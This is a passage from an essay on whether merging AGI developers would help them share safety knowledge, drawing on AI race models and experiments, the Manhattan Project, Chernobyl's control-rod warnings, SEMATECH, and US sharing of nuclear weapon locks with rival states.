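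In the result most relevant to sharing, Gan shows that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all of them forward, so each would weigh all the danger it added against its own gain from speed.

This is compatible with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the earlier model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, but their own strengths don't change. Gan's labs receive everything their rivals have discovered and so become equally strong. Complete sharing then ends the competition, whereas a merger is supposed to make sharing easier by ending the competition first.

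But this doesn't explain why a lab would start publishing. Any lab could regain an advantage by keeping some research private, and even a delay in publishing gives it a temporary head start. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers would therefore restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. The result also depends on labs publishing what makes models more capable, because they would still have a reason to race if they published only their safeguards.

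In the model, better safety knowledge reduces risk, but the labs cancel part of the gain by racing faster. Gan tests what happens if safety research teaches the labs 25% more, which is roughly what pooling their findings might do. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. In the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. A developer that expects this response from its rivals has less reason to give them a safeguard.

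Gan's contest formula also gives a rough estimate of *a*. If three labs are level and one gives the others a safeguard that lets them arrive a month sooner, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, so *a* is about 0.016. If the safeguard saves them six months, *a* is about 0.09. With the numbers in the earlier illustration, a lab would share anything that saved its rivals less than about two and a half months.

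That figure assumes the lab would lose twice the value of the prize in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, the lab loses only its own expected earnings, two-thirds of the prize, and the limit would then be about 24 days. How much a company shares could therefore depend heavily on whether its leaders consider harm to others.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord won't slow the race. Audits might still lead labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share used for safety under a common rule, it would be 4%. The model doesn't cover how well audits would find problems.

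These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real companies' behaviour. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% on capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs in the model choose that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong.

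No level of competition would produce the 50% figure if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than an overall forecast. Unlike real companies, the modelled labs also can't change speed partway through, react to a rival's lead, or earn money from customers along the way. A company with a profitable product may be less desperate to win.

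### An experiment with a simulated race

The models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave in a race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the opponent did. From the sixth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players split the prize if they were tied.

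Anyone who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play more safely than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10% group later.

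They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take more risks, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect of being behind also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Since the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, another experiment should test them before anyone relies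 on them.

The experiment's design limits what it can show about a merger. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without competition for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Most importantly, nobody had any safety knowledge to share or withhold. If developers copy each other's openness as these players copied each other's risk-taking, one company's early warnings might encourage others to send theirs, but the experiment didn't test that.

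### Why anyone discloses

Most of this work explains how fast competitors go and how much effort they put into safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, for example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses only whether to race, but they reject that argument. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each country knows, and leave for future research why a country would choose to reveal something. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader does choose what to share, but it shares in exchange for a rival's restraint.

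Economists have studied disclosure more directly in research races between firms. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither firm knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, for instance through a patent, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm stays silent, it can work on the second stage alone, but it risks the rival also solving the first stage and claiming part of the reward.

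In equilibrium, a firm discloses a solution it finds early and withholds one it finds later. Early on, the rival is unlikely to give up soon, so the firm takes the certain reward. Later, the rival is close to concluding that the problem is impossible and may quit if the firm stays silent. A firm that goes long enough without finding a solution drops out. So a firm's willingness to disclose may change over time even if its rival and the prize stay the same.

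This case differs from most safety knowledge in the reward for disclosing, since a company gains little by admitting its own failures. A reporting scheme that gave companies public credit for early warnings, or protected them from penalties, would supply some of the missing incentive without a merger.

Song and Zhao also find that when the first stage is probably solvable but expensive, one firm working alone can be more likely to finish the project than two that compete, because fear of losing makes competitors give up too soon. If that held for costly safety research, it would be an argument for pooling the research, but not evidence that the people doing it would pass on bad news. None of these models includes embarrassment, legal liability or a security rule, any of which could keep the engineer with the broken filter quiet even after every competitor had joined the same project.

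## Whether people in one organisation share what they know

After a merger, the engineer with the broken filter would work for the same organisation as the people who need the warning. Nuclear programmes have already brought people together in this way. The United States ran its atomic bomb programme as one project during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union later owned every nuclear power station on its territory. Neither programme contained commercial rivals, yet people in both handled dangerous equipment without knowing things that colleagues elsewhere had already worked out. Chip makers in Japan and the United States tried a more limited arrangement, in which they did some research together but continued to compete.

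### Need to know at Oak Ridge

The US Army controlled the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The Army usually protected secrets by compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their work (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*, 1961). At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, large plants separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. A chemist there was threatened with prison for calling uranium anything but its code name, "Tuballoy" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview*, 2006).

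The physicist Richard Feynman worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that senior staff at the Oak Ridge plant knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them didn't know what they were doing at all. The plant's chemists had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos hadn't helped. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, asked to visit the plant. The Army objected because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

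When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium-235 the same way, and they said they would. Then he asked whether it would explode, which hadn't occurred to them.

If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, the neutrons from each splitting atom split further atoms, and the chain reaction can release enough radiation to kill people nearby. Army officers knew roughly how much a bomb needed (about 20 kilograms, in Feynman's recollection) and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium. But they didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split atoms. Feynman says a hundredth of the amount could be enough for a chain reaction in a solution.

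Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to note every place where uranium would collect, and two groups of physicists calculated how much could safely accumulate. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge with the results and found the danger worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium stacked in one room, for instance, but not those on the other side of the wall. The staff could reduce the danger fairly simply, by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

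The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations. Its engineers also redesigned the plant that would handle the separated uranium, to prevent any single stuck valve from causing a dangerous build-up. A few months later, Feynman came back to check the drawings. He pointed at a symbol he didn't recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that they had overlooked it.

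The Army had withheld physics that was elementary at Los Alamos, and it had no commercial reason to do so. A need-to-know rule works only if whoever applies it knows what other people need. The officers didn't understand slow neutrons, and the chemists couldn't ask about a danger they had never heard of. Segrè discovered the gap by chance, on a visit about something else. A security officer in an AGI project would have similar difficulty deciding who should hear about the broken filter, because that requires knowing which other teams rely on a filter with the same weakness.

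Secrecy was only part of the problem. The physicist Hugh Paxton, whose short history of the field appears in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), points out that the wartime plants' designers had no tested guidance on avoiding chain reactions. The necessary experiments required enriched uranium and plutonium, which the plants had yet to produce. An Oak Ridge team carried out some of the earliest experiments at Los Alamos in 1946. So Los Alamos could have explained the basic danger sooner, but it couldn't have supplied tested limits. Feynman was also speaking to an audience years later, and may have exaggerated how close the plant came to disaster to make a better story.

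### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Before Los Alamos existed, the government had spread research on the bomb's physics over at least nine universities and institutes. Hawkins and colleagues report that even the early work suffered seriously because the researchers weren't in one place. The scientists due to join the new laboratory wanted free communication inside it, because physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work together on problems nobody could foresee. Many of the scientists had also seen compartmentalisation obstruct other war research. A remote site made free communication easier for the Army to accept, since the staff would have few outsiders to talk to.

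Of these cases, Los Alamos best supports the idea that a merger helps experts share what they know. It brought scattered specialists together and let them talk, which they needed to do the work. But they were trying to build something quickly, and that gives people a stronger reason to exchange ideas than to report their own failures.

Feynman describes how open the laboratory was. When he arrived, still in his twenties, the physicist Robert Serber stood at a blackboard and explained everything that an earlier group had worked out about the bomb. The whole scientific staff held meetings, and Feynman could tell famous physicists to their faces that they were wrong. Few others did, although security rules didn't stop them. Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist to visit, sent for Feynman before one meeting because everybody else was too in awe of Bohr to say when an idea was bad.

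The openness didn't extend to everyone either. The Army had sent young recruits with engineering ability to run the laboratory's calculating machines, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, and they completed nine problems in the next three months, working nights and inventing better methods. Feynman credits the explanation alone. But the group had also begun running two or three problems at once, and had a new supervisor in place of one who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, so the explanation probably accounts for only part of the ninefold improvement.

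Free discussion did not always make the laboratory safer either. Because of wartime urgency, Los Alamos scientists brought pieces of plutonium and uranium close to a chain reaction by hand. Those who kept doing so after the first fatal accident almost certainly knew about it, but according to Paxton's history, the laboratory switched to remote control only after a second one killed the physicist Louis Slotin in 1946.

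Openness also helped a spy. Britain sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), and one of those at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Managers of an AGI project who remembered Fuchs would be tempted, with some reason, to bring back compartmentalisation.

### One state and its reactors

The Soviet Union built several nuclear power stations with the same type of reactor, the RBMK. On 26 April 1986, the RBMK in Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, went out of control during a test and destroyed itself. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken an improbable number of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this plausible at the time. It revised its view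 in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which puts much more weight on the reactor's design and on earlier warnings that had led to almost no action.

One of those warnings was an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactive material from Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK in the series. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a single fuel channel. A ministry commission set up the following year seems to have understood that the reactor's design was at fault. It asked for studies of whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate, and the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, wanted an additional, faster system. The faster system was not built before 1986, and nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants what had really caused the accident.

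These plants did get a new rule about the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of neutron absorption still inside the reactor. If the margin fell below 15 rods, the operators had to shut the reactor down. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limit was meant to help them spread power evenly through the reactor. The documents left out the fact that with a low margin the emergency shutdown system could make the reaction stronger. The colonel at Oak Ridge had also wanted to hand over rules without the reasons for them.

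Engineers measured this effect of the shutdown system in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. Operators slow an RBMK by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water sat below the graphite. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to enter fully.

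News of this second problem did reach the other plants. In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit operators to 150 fully withdrawn rods, out of 211 in reactors like Unit 4. But nobody put that limit into the operating procedures or corrected the rods. Many of those involved apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten. The proposed limit was also poor, since a reactor could have met it with a margin of only three to five rods.

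During the test in 1986, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. A later calculation put the margin at eight rods. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each reading, so the operators probably didn't know how low the margin was. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged within seconds. INSAG says nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the falling rods were probably decisive.

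| Warning | Who understood it | What the other plants heard | What changed before Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | A ministry commission, at least in part | That a fuel channel was defective | A minimum reactivity margin, without its safety reason |
| Control-rod effect, 1983 | The start-up engineers and both institutes | That a limit on withdrawn rods was coming | Neither the procedures nor the rods |

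The Leningrad case was mainly a failure to communicate, and a rule requiring the ministry to circulate honest accident reports might have prevented it. Such a rule would have helped less with the control rods, because the designers had already written to every plant. The larger failure in that case was that nobody acted, although communication was also poor. The letter told the plants about a coming restriction, but the operators never learned that pressing the shutdown button when the margin was low could increase the reactor's power.

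State ownership had left responsibility divided. One ministry was responsible for the reactor's design, another ran the power stations, and several institutes had to agree to any change. Until 1984 the safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the design. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprints, concluded that nobody was fully responsible for the safety of a working plant. It also found that bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put planned electricity production ahead of safety. A ministry's production targets could evidently put much the same pressure on staff as competition does. An AGI project that had promised its member governments results by a certain date would create similar pressure.

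The fault could have been fixed before the accident. Less than a month and a half afterward, officials announced the main technical improvements, including raising the minimum margin to 30 rods. Designers later added an emergency system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds, and removed the water columns beneath the ordinary rods.

The Soviet Union was slower to tell other countries. Five days after the Chernobyl accident, V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, gave its director an account that blamed the design, and the country's leaders were sent the same account in a letter of 9 May. By early June, reports identifying several design defects had reached the government's investigators. The experts who went to Vienna in August didn't mention the flaw in the rods. They first acknowledged it at a conference in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something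 like it must have happened. Having a single owner made it easier to present one misleading account.

Much of this detail comes from the Soviet commission, which was appointed by the country's new regulator and wanted to correct the blame placed on the operators. INSAG accepts most of the commission's criticism of the design but still calls some of the operators' actions badly misjudged, especially their decision to change the test procedure on the spot.

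### Rivals who share a laboratory

Semiconductor companies have pooled research without merging. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in Japan's VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, and the government paid some of the cost. VLSI stands for "very large-scale integration", which means fitting far more components onto a chip. The companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory to work on shared problems, such as printing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals. They did the work closest to their products, including chip design, in their own laboratories.

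In 1987, fourteen leading American chip makers responded to Japanese competition by founding SEMATECH, a consortium that received 100 million dollars a year from the US government. Members had to contribute staff as well as money, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, so engineers from competing firms worked side by side. Members originally planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but a good process was one of a chip maker's main advantages, and they were reluctant to reveal theirs. Within a few years, the consortium had turned most of its attention to the American companies that made chip-making machines. Every member wanted better machines and could help improve them without showing the others how it used them.

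AI companies might similarly build tests and monitoring tools together but keep private the training methods that make a model both safer and more useful. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer that expected the partners to compete again had good reason to withhold its best safeguard. Members of SEMATECH and the VLSI project never stopped competing, so the two consortia are better evidence about a joint safety laboratory than about a full merger.

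Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH membership committed companies to spend more on research that also benefits others, or let them spend less because they no longer duplicated each other's work. Using data on American semiconductor companies from 1971 to 1993, they found that members spent a smaller share of their sales on research than they otherwise would have, which favours the second explanation. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant.

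A fall in spending is at best indirect evidence of sharing, since it doesn't show what the engineers told each other. Reason takes the study to mean that the government was paying for research the companies would have done anyway. That could be true even if the companies shared the results.

Less duplication would also help AI safety in some ways and harm it in others. Five companies don't each need to write the same set of test questions. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each had already tested its own, and the repetition was useful because a second team looked in different places. If a joint laboratory led its members to cut their own safety teams, they might save money but miss more faults.

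### What would have helped

The most useful step at Oak Ridge was letting someone who understood the danger walk through the plant. A merged AGI project could do this deliberately, by clearing a few safety staff to visit every team and look for problems the teams wouldn't recognise. The project would need to choose these people carefully, because they would know a great deal, and a spy like Fuchs among them could do more harm than one confined to a single team.

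A duty to report comes next, and it should cover near misses. In a talk that Schlesser reprints, given at a 1973 course on preventing nuclear chain reactions, the safety specialist Roy Reider listed a system for recording near misses among the fundamentals of safety. He also described a series of explosions that had killed six employees at the laboratory where he worked. He had twice asked for proper operating procedures there, and colleagues told him that by asking he had done his part. He disagreed, because he hadn't yet tried every way he had of getting the procedures.

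By that standard, the Soviet designers' duty didn't end with their 1984 letter. Somebody should have been required to answer it, and somebody else should have checked a few months later whether the plants had changed their procedures. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed dissent channel, which would require managers to resolve each complaint, would come closer to meeting that standard than a faster way of sending alerts.

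The recipient also needs the power to act on the knowledge. Feynman got his way in five minutes because Oppenheimer had told him to refuse responsibility on the laboratory's behalf, and because the colonel could decide on the spot. Staff at the Soviet plants couldn't make important changes without the designers, who bore no responsibility for running the plants.

Who should hold that power is less obvious. Paxton argues for the supervisor closest to the work, because detailed rules from a distant office encourage staff to assume that someone else is keeping them safe. But a supervisor at Chernobyl couldn't have redesigned the control rods. A single AGI project would probably need local supervisors who could halt a training run and a central body that could order every team to replace a faulty safeguard. Both would have to explain their orders, since the Chernobyl operators might have taken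 the 15-rod limit more seriously if they had known the real reason for it.

The evidence for protecting people who report problems is weaker. At Los Alamos, Feynman drew attention to a hole in the security fence by repeatedly leaving through the gate and coming back in through the hole. The sergeant called a lieutenant and tried to have Feynman jailed, although a plainer report might have gone better. The Soviet commission describes an operator who made mistaken decisions during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. He was not prosecuted, and later wrote frankly about what he had done and what designers should learn from it. Protection from punishment may have made that easier, but neither example lets us compare protected staff with unprotected staff.

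Four cases can refute the claim that having the same employer is enough to make people share safety knowledge, but they aren't enough to estimate how often people fail to share it, because investigators and memoirists wrote about the failures and nobody counted the warnings that reached the right person. One of the programmes was also racing to build a weapon in wartime, and another belonged to a dictatorship with no free press and, until shortly before the accident, no separate nuclear regulator. A project run by democracies in peacetime might handle bad news much better. The Soviet Union's failures may have had more to do with how it was governed than with its owning all the reactors, and these cases aren't enough to separate the two causes.

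## Whether rivals share safety knowledge without merging

AI companies might be able to share safety knowledge without merging, since even enemies have done so. The United States once deliberately told the Soviet Union about a way to keep nuclear weapons from being fired without permission. Having a single owner doesn't guarantee sharing either, as Soviet officials failed to pass warnings between reactors that the same state owned.

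In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to study when rival countries share safety knowledge. Ding compares four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power make its weapons safer. The United States shared what it knew with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia after 1994, but not with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests.

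### Coded locks

The study centres on the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by senior commanders. The United States developed these locks because it kept many weapons on allied bases in Europe, where an armed guard was sometimes almost the only safeguard against a rogue officer using one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons stationed there.

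A country benefits if its enemy's nuclear weapons also have locks against unauthorised launch, since that country would be the likely target. But helping the enemy install them has drawbacks. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire. Anyone who studies a lock closely may also learn how to defeat it, or learn something about the warhead it protects.

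Ding argues that the size of these drawbacks depends on how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple device with a rival just by revealing that it exists and is worth having, because a competent engineer can then build one without help. Sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so the two countries' specialists have to work together, and each side risks exposing secrets. Governments allow this only when regular technical contact has built trust. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and also identifies complexity and trust as the key factors in Ding's account.

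The first PALs were electromechanical locks with short codes. Later ones were part of the warhead's electronics, accepted several codes, and could disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Helping another country with PALs therefore involved much more in 1995 than in 1962.

An engineer who finds a phrasing that gets past a chatbot filter could warn another company about it, which requires sharing little more than an idea. The engineer could also help rebuild the other company's filter so that it blocks the phrasing without refusing harmless questions. That might take weeks of work alongside the company's staff, who would have to show the engineer how their model works.

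### Four chances to help

**The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963.** American officials volunteered the idea of locks on nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, unasked, because they feared a war that neither government had chosen. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton of the Defense Department described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained their purpose but revealed no circuit designs or codes. Nothing prevented this disclosure, since it needed no Soviet cooperation and revealed very little. The Soviet Union later used locking devices of its own, though it is hard to tell how much they owed to the American disclosure.

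**China, 1990 to 1999.** Chinese interest in PALs began before the period Ding studies. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and was asked for help with PALs. He took the request to Washington, but the Department of Energy refused it, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 the Chinese were also seeking cooperation on weapons safety. American and Chinese laboratories did exchange methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, through visits, workshops and one large demonstration, but the United States didn't share PALs. On Ding's theory, the two sides' specialists hadn't worked together closely enough for either government to risk it. A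 political scandal in 1999 ended the contacts between the weapons laboratories.

**Pakistan, 1998 to 2003.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost 100 million dollars on a secret programme to help secure the arsenal. The help included training in America and general equipment, such as night-vision goggles and helicopters, which was easy to share. American officials also debated whether to provide PALs, locks that go inside the warhead, but decided that the law didn't allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could turn their weapons off.

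**Russia, 1994 to 2007.** After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over several new countries, much of its plutonium and enriched uranium was badly guarded, and its weapons scientists often went unpaid. Russia needed help with all of this. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and the two countries' laboratories began working together directly. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement that let weapons scientists exchange unclassified information about preventing warhead accidents and theft. The Americans shared instruments for measuring nuclear material, systems for tracking it, and alarms for storage sites, and taught Russian staff how to use them. Specialists also compared ways to protect warheads from accidents such as fires. Both countries kept their warhead designs secret, and arguments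 over access to Russia's most sensitive sites slowed the work. Most of the remaining cooperation ended in late 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea.

### Whether the end of the Cold War is a better explanation

The Russian case has an obvious alternative explanation. The Cold War was over, Russia was short of money, and the American government feared what might happen to the weapons. It might have shared the same technology even if the scientists had never met.

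Ding argues that better relations made the exchange possible but weren't enough to produce it. The United States shared the idea of PALs with the Soviet Union during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War, and withheld the devices from Pakistan when the two countries were partners in a war. American and Russian specialists built trust by working together repeatedly, which allowed them to move on to more sensitive subjects. In 1988, before the Soviet Union fell, American and Soviet scientists had already visited each other's test sites to measure underground nuclear explosions. Their cooperation survived serious quarrels, such as the one over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

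| Case | Relations with the United States | What sharing required | Earlier technical contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Hostile | Describing an idea | Little | Shared |
| China | Friendlier from the 1970s, strained after 1989 | Detailed work between specialists | Many visits, few joint projects | Withheld |
| Pakistan | Sanctions in 1998, partners from 2001 | Detailed work between specialists | Little | Withheld |
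| Russia | Much better after 1991 | Detailed work between specialists | Close and growing | Shared |

This is good evidence that friendly relations are not all that matters, but it is less convincing as evidence that technical contact was the cause. The 1988 measurements took place because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed to them, so the contact was partly a result of the political thaw. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of complexity and contact from everything else that differed. Pakistan, for example, counts as a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the existing nuclear powers to help such states make or acquire nuclear weapons. The legal obstacle to helping Pakistan was therefore much greater than with Russia.

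How much the recipient already knows may also matter. Hecker notes that the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out about 45 when it stopped in 1996. American and Russian scientists met as equals, while China had more to learn. A recipient that already knows nearly everything gains little advantage from a safety exchange, so *a* is small in the earlier inequality for when a developer gains by sharing. Sharing would then be easiest between developers who are about equally advanced, even if they had no history of working together. However, the race models predict that such close rivals are also the most likely to cut corners on safety.

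The first two cases are also more alike than their outcomes suggest, because in both the United States kept back the details of how its own locks worked. The Soviet Union received the idea of a coded lock. China must already have had the idea, because its scientists asked for help with the locks by name. Only Russia received detailed help with something complex. Ding's study is therefore stronger evidence that rivals can pass on ideas than that they can pass on complete safeguards.

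### How politics reached the laboratories

Hecker's history of the American and Chinese laboratories shows how hard it is to keep technical contact separate from politics. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and argued for the cooperation at the time, so he writes as a sympathetic participant.

By 1994 Hecker and colleagues had concluded that China's weapons were less safe than they could be. China's designers had concentrated on reliability and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive inside goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. They also didn't seem to use the newer explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

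Hecker wanted the laboratories to build trust through ordinary science before working towards weapons safety. Ding's theory supports roughly the same path. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government oversaw it, and most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Americans lost touch with the people who had the safety problem, the Chinese weapons designers they had met in 1994.

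Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, in which American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. In 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen designs for America's most advanced warheads. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, add that the committee accused China of using the laboratory programme itself to gather intelligence, an accusation that independent experts disputed. After the report, the Chinese weapons laboratories broke off contact.

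A panel of American experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence that year. It agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety. According to Hecker, Congress and the administration ignored that advice.

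Both sides tried to restart the programme between 2003 and 2006. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, wanted a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The American official in charge could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The Cox Report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose own families suspected them of copying their work, and Qian wouldn't give way. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter. The scientists had known each other for two decades by then, but the trust between them wasn't enough to restart the programme.

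The American worries had some basis. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors came to learn how American laboratories train people, check their computer codes and tie experiments to theory, although he rejects the view that China built its arsenal mainly by theft. China's weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself in a similar way to the American ones. This kind of tacit knowledge is useful for safety and for almost everything else a weapons laboratory does. A company that let a competitor's safety researchers work beside its own staff would run a similar risk, because the visitors would learn how its best teams work as well as how its filter works.

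Close contact doesn't guarantee that anyone will discuss safety. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have cooperated since the early 1990s. Hecker reviewed Russian open sources and found a great deal of joint science relevant to nuclear weapons but little on security, safety or guarding nuclear material, though the most sensitive exchanges may not appear in public sources. But Chinese weapons scientists also wanted mainly science from the Americans. Hu Side, a former director of their laboratory, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The Americans cared more about Chinese safety than many of their Chinese counterparts did, and had to offer something else to get them to discuss it.

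Safety knowledge did reach China by a less direct route. American laboratories kept working with Chinese civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016 China opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, developed with American help. Hecker believes that the weapons sites benefited too, because China's civilian specialists could pass on what they had learned. An intermediary that both sides accept may pass on safety knowledge when the two main parties can't talk.

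Stanford University opened another indirect channel in 2014, a series of workshops for Chinese and American specialists. According to Brandt and Hecker, the organisers avoided most arguments over intellectual property by discussing threats and what a security system needs to do, and leaving each country to build its own equipment. The specialists worked through scenarios such as a terrorist attack with radioactive material. The choice of subject fits Ding's theory, since a list of threats is easy to share as an idea. The pandemic halted the workshops in 2020.

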